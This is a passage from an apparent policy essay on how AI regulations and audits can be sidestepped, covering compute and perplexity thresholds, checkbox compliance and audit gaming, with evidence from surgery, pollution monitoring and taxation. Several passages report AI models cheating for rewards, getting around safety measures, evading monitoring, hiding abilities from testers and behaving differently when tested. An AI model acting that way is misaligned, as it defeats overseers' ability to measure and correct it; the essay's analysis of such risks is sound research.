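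The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes models used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same passage, however, models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could therefore cite the preamble's exclusion to keep an internal model outside the Act, though a regulator could dispute this by citing the statement on systemic risk.

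The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, asks them to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life. However, it ties the full report on a model to putting that model on the market. A developer may therefore never write a full report on a model it keeps off the market, even if it has assessed the model's risks.

### Work done by a supplier nobody reviewed

Suppose the hospital's scheduling vendor sends patient lists to another company's language model to predict how long each operation will take. The committee reviewed the vendor and its manual but has never heard of the second company. If the vendor's contract allows this, nobody has broken a rule.

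The clothing industry has much better data on a similar problem. Brands inspect the factories they hire, but a factory may pass an order to a workshop that no inspector has visited. In *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (2021), Felipe Caro, Leonard Lane and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed more than 30,000 orders from a supply-chain manager, a company that arranges production for clothing brands. They found that factories had subcontracted 36% of the orders without permission.

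Factories that had subcontracted before were much more likely to do so again. For more than 80% of orders, the researchers could use such patterns to predict correctly whether a factory would subcontract. A buyer who assumed that factories never subcontracted would have been right for 64%. The prediction is therefore useful for deciding which factories to visit, though it would still be wrong about many orders.

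The 36% comes from one company's orders and does not show how much subcontracting the inspections caused. A factory with too few machines might subcontract even if nobody inspected it. A workshop the brand has never inspected is not necessarily worse than the factory that hired it, although unauthorised subcontracting often occurs alongside poor working conditions.

Nobody has published a comparable rate for AI, and it would be harder to obtain. A shirt buyer can visit the factory and count the machines, but a hospital that sends data to a vendor's server cannot see where the data goes next. The infrastructure managers in the CSIRO study complained that suppliers would not disclose which model was running. A contract can require vendors to name their suppliers, but the clothing data show that a contractual ban alone does not stop subcontracting.

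### Restrictions on American models and the use of open ones

Customers can also change supplier when a government restricts the one they use. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An open-weight model would have been difficult to withdraw, because anyone who has downloaded its published parameters can keep running it on their own computers.

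The episode gave businesses a reason to want an alternative. In *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives told Axios that they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), advocates of open models argue that companies need them to avoid depending on one kind of supplier.

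American companies have adopted many open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that start-ups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Those reasons would apply even if no American model had ever been withdrawn.

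The chairs' findings therefore do not show that the withdrawal caused users to switch to open models. Some may have switched because of it, but other known reasons are enough to explain the growth. The 19-day withdrawal would make a useful test. If it caused switching, Anthropic's customers should have moved to open models faster in June than its American rivals' customers did. Their behaviour after 1 July would show whether the move lasted.

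Even if users did switch, risk could rise or fall. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers does not have to send confidential data to an AI provider, but it loses the provider's monitoring for misuse. A regulator also cannot restrict the model by giving orders to one company. The House chairs consider the Chinese models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to them would be a big problem for research, because researchers can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

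### Thresholds on training compute

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the initial training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of the initial training at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

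where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It would be above the EU's threshold and below California's.

Compute is easy to assess because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to agree on which abilities are dangerous. But it measures what went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations takes 8 × 10²⁵, which puts it below California's threshold even though it is no safer.

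In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and "in many cases they used considerably less". These included some models that had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish confirmed that the figure also covers the later stages of training. Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

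Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded the training compute threshold. A developer with even one model above the threshold is still subject to SB 53, although its smaller models do not count as frontier models.

The forum post raises a wider worry about proposed international agreements on AI. Some rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If training such a model takes less compute than the planners assumed, a smaller, unmonitored cluster may be enough.

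McCandlish said that Anthropic had been recommending a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. The company believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the change to bring in more of its own models than of most other developers'. A lower number would buy time, but continued gains in efficiency would eventually carry capable models below that one as well. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much it speeds up research. (Another option is to attach duties to companies instead of models.)

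### Staying small on purpose

Developers could also deliberately keep a training run below a threshold. American companies faced a similar choice under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting and an outside auditor to check those controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission first applied the requirements to companies whose outside investors held at least $75 million in shares. It repeatedly postponed them for smaller companies, which Congress permanently exempted from the auditor's check in 2010.

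In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman studied how companies responded to the threshold. Compared with other firms, companies with a reason to stay below it invested less and paid more cash to shareholders. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, published more bad news and reported lower earnings. Each of these actions could hold down the figure that determined whether the company needed an audit.

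Some of this avoidance changed the companies themselves. A firm that invests less stays smaller, so fewer people may lose money if its accounts are wrong. But a company can also move shares from outsiders to insiders without changing its business or its accounting. Trimming an AI training run would resemble investing less if it made the model less capable, but it would resemble moving shares if the developer made up the difference with better methods.

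If developers were limiting training compute to avoid SB 53, many models should have used just under 10²⁶ operations and few just over. Outsiders cannot check for this pattern, because most labs keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Kaplan's remark that many Claude models used considerably less than 10²⁶ suggests greater efficiency rather than avoidance, since a developer avoiding the law would only need to stay just below the threshold. Anthropic's support for a lower threshold also makes avoidance on its part less likely. Neither piece of evidence rules out avoidance by other developers.

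### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen and takes better methods into account (Pachocki, 2026). Developers could then agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

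To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text of N tokens and records the probability pᵢ that it assigned to each token before seeing it. The loss, L, is the average surprise:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^L

If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen between four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on perplexity is a floor that developers agree not to go below.

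A more efficient training method lowers perplexity even if compute stays the same, so a perplexity limit would catch gains that a compute threshold misses. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Tenobrus, of the evaluation group METR, considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone for this reason.

However, developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks such as writing code. He compared OpenAI's models on a scale of overall capability. The scores below come from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese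 news site 凤凰网科技.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning.

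Kaplan's main worry for the future is that a limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks for rewards, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The underlying problem, according to Mills, is that as models become more capable, they get better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety measures.

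Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab gains 10 points of capability a year from pretraining and 10 from reinforcement learning, and that each pretraining point adds 1 unit of risk while each reinforcement learning point adds 2. The lab adds 30 units of risk a year. A limit then stops its progress in pretraining, and the lab responds by raising its gains from reinforcement learning to 15 points a year. Its progress slows from 20 points a year to 15, but it still adds 30 units of risk. The limit removes 10 units and the response adds 10, an offset rate of 100%.

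The effect of a limit on perplexity depends on how much more labs can get out of reinforcement learning, and on whether it is riskier. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence on the first point. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over, especially once a limit has left labs with no other way to improve. The models in the data were not subject to any limit, so they cannot show how hard a restricted lab would try to improve its models by other means.

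Kaplan also expects labs to find the measure easy to manipulate. They could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which a developer could surely build. It might assign almost no probability to any word with a Z in it, so each of those words would add to its measured loss.

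Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, and could form one part of a good system. They note that Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure does not capture progress outside pretraining and is difficult to compare between labs. Kaplan would also track perplexity, alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions would capture the progress from reinforcement learning that perplexity misses, but they are harder to measure than loss. A model that is good at evading monitoring might also hide that ability from its testers.

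## Passing a review without becoming safer

A company can also declare its system, submit to every check and end up with a system no safer than before. In the worked example, review halved the harm from each use that went through it. If review had removed no harm, the total would have stayed at 220 units, even though 60 of the 100 uses would have passed.

An organisation can get such an approval through checkbox compliance or audit gaming. Checkbox compliance means meeting a rule's requirements on paper without changing practice, as when a hospital has a monitoring plan for its AI scheduler that nobody reads. Audit gaming means changing the thing that reviewers measure, or behaving differently while they measure it, so that the result looks better than ordinary practice. A hospital does this if it follows its monitoring plan only in the week of an inspection. An inspector who watched staff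 at work on a day arranged in advance would detect the checkbox compliance but not the gaming.

### How paperwork comes to stand for practice

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, from company accounts to hospitals and universities. Few auditors could judge an operation or a lecture, so they examined whether the hospital or university had objectives, procedures and records of its own checks. Power calls this the "control of control". An organisation that wants to pass has to produce evidence that auditors can use, even if that evidence has little to do with the quality of the work.

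Power thought auditing could go wrong in two opposite ways. Some organisations leave the audit to a compliance officer or a committee, who deals with the auditors while everybody else carries on as before. Power calls this decoupling, and it amounts to checkbox compliance. In others, staff rearrange their work around whatever leaves a record, much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers who drill pupils for a test. The book is an interpretation of British institutions, and Power did not try to count how many audits go wrong in either way.

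America's Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left open what an employer had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which drew on a survey of 346 organisations, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that employers filled the gap with visible structures such as written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. These signalled that an employer took the law seriously, but managers could adopt them without changing whom they hired or promoted.

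Judges then began to treat the structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, so employers had in effect helped decide what counted as compliance. Edelman and four colleagues traced this deference in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It became more common over time, especially when a case depended on something about the employer that judges could not observe directly.

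A structure that starts out as symbolic can still do some good. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Training managers about bias did little to increase the share of women and black men in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for the result led to the broadest gains. A reviewer who recorded only that each employer had a diversity programme would have missed this difference.

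### Surgical checklists

Surgery is a clearer test of checkbox compliance because researchers can count deaths as well as completed forms. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Among other things, they confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, introduce themselves by name, and count the sponges at the end.

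In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Manila. They recorded what happened to patients before and after introducing the checklist with the help of a local team at each hospital.

The Canadian province of Ontario went further and, from July 2010, required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared health records for operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted one.

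| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| Sample after the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Both falls | Neither fall |

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who helped to found the study of patient safety, doubted those reports. He argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial on the Ontario study, that the checklist had probably failed because teams were not really using it.

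Urbach and colleagues did not watch any operations, so they could not check this. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations at an American children's hospital. The hospital's electronic records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut. In the observed operations, teams carried out an average of four of that part's 13 checks, and no team completed all 13.

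That is one of the clearest recorded cases of checkbox compliance, but it doesn't prove the same thing happened in Ontario. Ontario's patients were already unlikely to die, so a checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. In the 2009 study, the death rate at the four hospitals in richer countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out a halving but not a modest benefit. Three months may also be too short for surgical teams to change their habits.

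The 2009 result may also overstate the checklist's effect. The study had no control group, though people often call it a trial. Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital with its own past, so the measured effect would include anything else that improved in those months. Staff also knew that researchers were recording their results, although the researchers' presence in the operating room did not account for the fall in complications.

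Haugen and colleagues used a stronger design in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). At two Norwegian hospitals, surgical specialties adopted the checklist one at a time in random order, so the researchers could compare those using it with those still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant.

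The checklist probably prevents harm when teams go through it properly, and Ontario's result probably came partly from box-ticking and partly from there being little harm to prevent. The compliance reports don't show how much each contributed. If every hospital reports close to 100% compliance, nobody can compare the hospitals that used the checklist with the ones that only ticked the boxes.

### Cleaner air one day in six

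In audit gaming, an organisation changes its practice, but only while someone is measuring it. To detect this, a researcher needs a second measurement that the organisation has not prepared for. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data for this purpose.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particles in outdoor air and uses readings from more than 1,200 sites to decide which counties meet them. At most of these sites, someone has to collect a filter and send it to a laboratory. According to EPA figures from 1993, this cost about $41,000 a year for a site that measured every day and $21,000 for one that measured every sixth day. Many sites therefore measured only every sixth day. The EPA publishes the dates before the year begins, so anyone can look up when the monitors will be on.

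Zou's second measurement came from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning. It detects particles by how much sunlight they block, in squares ten kilometres across, and takes a reading whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. In simplified form, Zou estimated

ln(A) = βD + controls

where A is the satellite's reading around a site, and D is 1 on an unmonitored day and 0 on a monitored one. The controls are for the site, the time of year, the day of the week and the weather. β is then roughly the percentage by which pollution is higher on unmonitored days. Since a six-day cycle keeps moving through the days of the week, hardly anything else that affects pollution should follow it.

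Across 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was level across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth, when it was monitored.

Zou then looked for the same gap in places where nobody had a reason to create it. He found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around some 800 sites that track other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the six-day calendar, but have no legal limit to enforce. Sites that measured every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, which could have been chance.

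The most convincing check uses 490 sites that retired their six-day monitors. The national calendar continued, so Zou knew on which days each monitor would have run. While the monitors were working, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days at these sites was about 2.1%. The gap closed after the monitors were retired because pollution rose on the days they would have run, while it changed little on other days.

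This means that polluters cut back briefly when the monitor was on and otherwise did what they would have done anyway, rather than saving their dirtiest work for unmonitored days. In the terms of the choice model, the offset rate was close to zero, and monitoring made the air slightly cleaner one day in six. But the readings made the air look cleaner than it usually was, and a county whose readings stay under the limit avoids the stricter rules that would have cleaned its air on the other five days.

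The gap was widest when it was most useful. It exceeded 7% when particle levels in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and vanished when they had been far below it. If a county with a true level of 15.5 kept up a 7% gap all year, its monitors would record about 14.5 and it would appear to comply. (No county need have managed that, because the large gaps followed bad months.)

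Zou suspects local governments of coordinating some of this. Factories rarely see last month's readings, but the agencies that run the monitors do, and the penalties fall on the whole county. The agencies can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 such warnings and found that agencies were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day, which would account for about 100 of them. Agencies should issue warnings when the air is bad, whether or not it is being monitored that day.

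### Monitors that stop on bad days

An agency can also avoid a bad reading by skipping the measurement. American air monitors are usually allowed to miss up to a quarter of their required samples every three months, and the EPA leaves the missing days out of its calculations. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looked for monitors that were unusually likely to stop on days when the local government expected dirty air.

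Mu and colleagues started with an air quality monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed faulty equipment, and the monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed. But the city issued 21 air quality alerts between 2007 and 2014, and Mu and colleagues found that on those days the monitor's chance of producing a reading fell by 28 percentage points from its usual 88%.

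The economists repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. With so many tests, some monitors will look suspicious by chance, so they also gave each monitor random alert dates and measured how often those produced a pattern as strong as the real one. They then applied a standard correction for running many tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties already breaking an air quality limit were 64% more likely to be suspicious than monitors elsewhere in the same state.

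EPA officials offered the innocent explanation that agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance when they expect pollution, so that the equipment will be ready. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors then missed the peaks they were supposed to catch. Neither side can establish what anyone intended, but intent makes no difference to the accuracy of the record. Mu and colleagues used nearby monitors, where there were any, to estimate the missing readings, and calculated that 23% of these missing days at suspicious monitors would have exceeded the level of the annual limit.

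The study tests individual monitors, so it doesn't show that American air data are generally unreliable. Most of the 1,359 monitors gave no sign of strategic shutdowns.

### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

Gaming can do more than spoil a record. New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in 1990, and surgeons' own rates soon afterwards. To be fair to those who took on difficult cases, it adjusted the figures:

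adjusted death rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × state average

A statistical model uses patients' ages and illnesses to predict how many will die. Suppose three of a surgeon's 100 patients die, the model predicted three deaths, and the state average is 3%. The surgeon's adjusted rate is 3%. If the surgeon records more illnesses and the model predicts four deaths instead, the adjusted rate drops to 2.25%, although the same three patients have died.

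Surgeons and hospitals started recording more illnesses. The share of New York's bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991, according to Green and Wintfeld's *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995). Patients can't have become that much sicker in two years. Some doctors may have exaggerated, while others may have begun recording conditions they used to leave out.

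A surgeon could also turn down patients who looked likely to die, especially if the model underestimated the danger. A study of bypass patients would not detect this, because the rejected patients would be missing from it. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues avoided this problem in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) by following elderly people who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which had introduced similar report cards, with other states between 1987 and 1994.

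After the report cards were introduced, surgeons operated on healthier patients than before. Heart attack patients as a whole cost more to treat and did worse, and the sickest suffered most. The economists concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run.

Defenders of the report cards can cite results that look just as strong. In *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994), Hannan and colleagues reported that adjusted deaths after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. The adjustment depends on which illnesses were recorded, but Peterson and colleagues (1998) found an improvement without it. Among elderly bypass patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They also found no increase in the share of patients who left the state for surgery.

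These findings are compatible because Hannan and Peterson counted only people who had the operation, while Dranove and colleagues also counted people who did not. Bypass surgery in New York may have become safer while some of the people who most needed it went without. If Dranove and colleagues are right that heart attack patients did worse overall, the harm outside the published figures was greater than the benefit within them, so the offset rate was above 100%.

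A company that sells diagnostic AI could produce the same effect by leaving the hardest scans out of its test, or by advising hospitals not to use the tool on hard-to-diagnose patients. That advice may be good, but those patients would still need a diagnosis, and the published accuracy would not include them. New York's early bias audits raise a similar question. Nearly every published ratio cleared the usual threshold, but outsiders don't know what the unpublished ratios were.

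### An AI company's account of its own safeguards

AI has no equivalent of Zou's satellite, so there is less evidence on both kinds of hollow compliance. Some of the best evidence comes from reviews of Anthropic's own reports. In August 2026 the company published an assessment of its models as of mid-July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low. In February it had rated that risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

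The evaluation group METR saw the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

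A reader of the public report would therefore have reached roughly the right conclusion about the risk, but for a less secure reason. Limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, while good monitoring would still be useful then. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

METR found a gap between the published evidence and fuller evidence. This does not prove checkbox compliance, which would require showing that Anthropic described safeguards it did not operate, or that writing the report changed nothing inside the company. A company may also have good reasons to withhold examples, such as to avoid helping people get round its monitoring. METR based its own review solely on the internal report and described the work as relatively lightweight, which puts the review close to Power's "control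 of control".

Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points after hearing the company's comments. The arrangement is still worrying because auditors' findings can depend heavily on who hires them, as an earlier reform of factory pollution audits in India showed.

METR had much better access for two reviews it published on 5 November. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR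 had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help its competitors.

Closer access thus improved the review while making it harder for anyone else to check. Outsiders can judge the arguments in the public report, but they have to trust METR's account of what it saw in private.

The Next Web's headline concerns a more concrete gap. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that for eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons. A tester using the public product would probably have found the filters working, even though they did not cover everyone who used the models. Anthropic's disclosure of the gap is a reason to value such reports even where their conclusions are weak.

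Critics have also accused Anthropic of something closer to Edelman's symbolic structures. The company has two safety documents, its scaling policy and a "frontier compliance framework" that it wrote to satisfy SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the second is weaker and contains nothing binding on the models Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. A weaker legal document does little harm if the company follows its stricter one, but Edelman's research suggests that, over time, officials and courts may come to accept the weaker one as sufficient for compliance. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening with AI.

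Audit gaming is even harder to establish. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results on various alignment tests, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, a concern METR (2026) had raised in March about an earlier Anthropic report. A company has no need to game a test if it can choose which claims to make, and Cotra's broader objection is that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could prove false.

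### The same model at 99% and at 19%

A test result can also mislead even when nobody games the test, because testers can score the same answers in different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It grouped the questions into families of four closely related ones.

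On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. On a stricter score, which requires a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions, the same five models averaged 86%.

Much of the drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent of each other, its chance of being right four times in a row is

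0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

The two scores measure different things, so the lower one does not mean that the models failed under harder conditions or that their developers had trained them to pass the easier test. Someone who asks a chatbot for one fact and can check it may care only about the first score, but a hospital whose scheduler has to read four documents correctly before it books an operation needs the second.

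The failure rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers looked for questions that models would get wrong. They kept a question as the starting point for a family only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. Questions that required a model to interpret a picture accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a reviewer who tested only text would have missed most of them.

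Weaker models benefit far more from a favourable choice of measure. Kelly and colleagues also counted the families each model could solve at least once in four tries. All 12 models whose scores they plotted did this for at least 98% of the families, but the least reliable was consistent on fewer than 19%. Its vendor could truthfully enter either number on a form such as the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, and each city would have to ask what the number meant.

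## How much risk moves: measurements from tax, pollution, banking and policing

The offset rate is the rise in harm outside a review divided by the fall in harm inside it, so researchers need to measure both to calculate it. They have done this in several older fields. In some, the rise outside cancelled nearly all the benefit, while in others harm fell both inside and outside.

### Ecuador's tax notices

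In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority emailed companies that seemed to have declared too little revenue. It identified them using companies' reports of how much they bought from each supplier, along with data from banks, card companies and customs. It had never used this information systematically on a large scale before. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied what happened after almost 8,000 of these notices in *Dodging the Taxman*.

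Most companies ignored the notices. Between 11% and 19% of the notices led to an amended return, depending on the tax year. Some emails never reached the right person, but the authority also had little power to make companies respond. It could prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which was expensive.

The later notices told each company how much revenue the authority had calculated. Companies that then corrected their declared revenue raised it by an average of 93 cents for each dollar it had fallen short of that figure, and many matched the figure exactly. But the companies also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each dollar of revenue they added, an offset rate of 96%. Since they paid tax on revenue minus costs, only 4 cents of each added dollar was taxable.

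A sample notice lists declared revenue of $190,500 and calculated revenue of $255,300, a gap of $64,800. A company that responded in the average way would have added about $60,300 of revenue and $57,900 of costs. At Ecuador's rates, it would have owed about $510 more tax, compared with $13,770 more if it had closed the whole gap and left its costs unchanged.

Carrillo and colleagues compared each company's returns before and after its notice, without a separate control group. This is reasonable here because the notices concerned past years, so the company's actual sales and purchases could no longer change. Companies that received no notice rarely amended their returns, and a placebo test on them showed no significant change in revenue, costs or tax.

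Costs were harder to verify than revenue because reports from other companies only establish a minimum. If customers report paying a company $255,300 and it declares revenue of $190,500, it has left something out. But a minimum can't show the authority whether declared costs are too high. A company whose suppliers report sales of $50,000 to it can claim costs of $90,000 and say that the rest went to suppliers who filed no report. Disproving this takes a full audit. Companies most often changed the line "Other Administrative Costs", which is particularly hard to check.

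Some of the added costs may have been genuine. The authority's staff looked for companies with suspiciously low profits relative to revenue, so a company could attract less attention by understating both revenue and costs. A company that did this had evaded less tax than its revenue gap suggested. Carrillo and colleagues think at least some of the costs were fake. More than a quarter of the notified companies had originally declared no revenue, which is unlikely to have been a mistake.

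The notices raised about $2 million in tax. The companies that amended their returns would have paid around $23 million more if they had matched the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else. If every company in the last two rounds had done so, the total would have been $193 million. Most of the money was therefore lost because companies ignored the notices, and their evasion stayed where it was.

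### From air to water, and from plant to plant

In a study of the Clean Air Act, Zou found that American polluters cut back on monitored days without polluting more on other days. But a second study of the Act found that polluters increased their pollution elsewhere.

When readings at one air monitor exceed a federal limit, the EPA can declare the whole county in breach, and the state then has to reduce pollution there. Gibson (2016), in *Regulation-induced pollution substitution*, found that states concentrated on plants within about a kilometre of the offending monitor. Gibson used companies' reports of toxic releases to compare changes at these plants with changes at plants that faced no such pressure. The regulated plants cut their particle emissions into the air by 38%, but their releases into water rose by 105%.

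Some pollution controls make this swap almost automatic. A wet scrubber, for example, traps particles by spraying liquid through exhaust gas, and the plant then has to get rid of the dirty liquid. Gibson cites a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality, then dumped the waste in the Allegheny River.

The percentages overstate the shift, because plants release roughly six times as much into the air as into water. Suppose a plant releases 600 pounds into the air and 100 into a river each year. A 38% cut removes 228 pounds from the air, and a 105% rise adds 105 pounds to the river, which offsets 46% of the cut by weight. The offset in harm could be higher or lower, depending on who breathes the air and who drinks the water. Many plants release nothing into water, so this figure does not apply to them.

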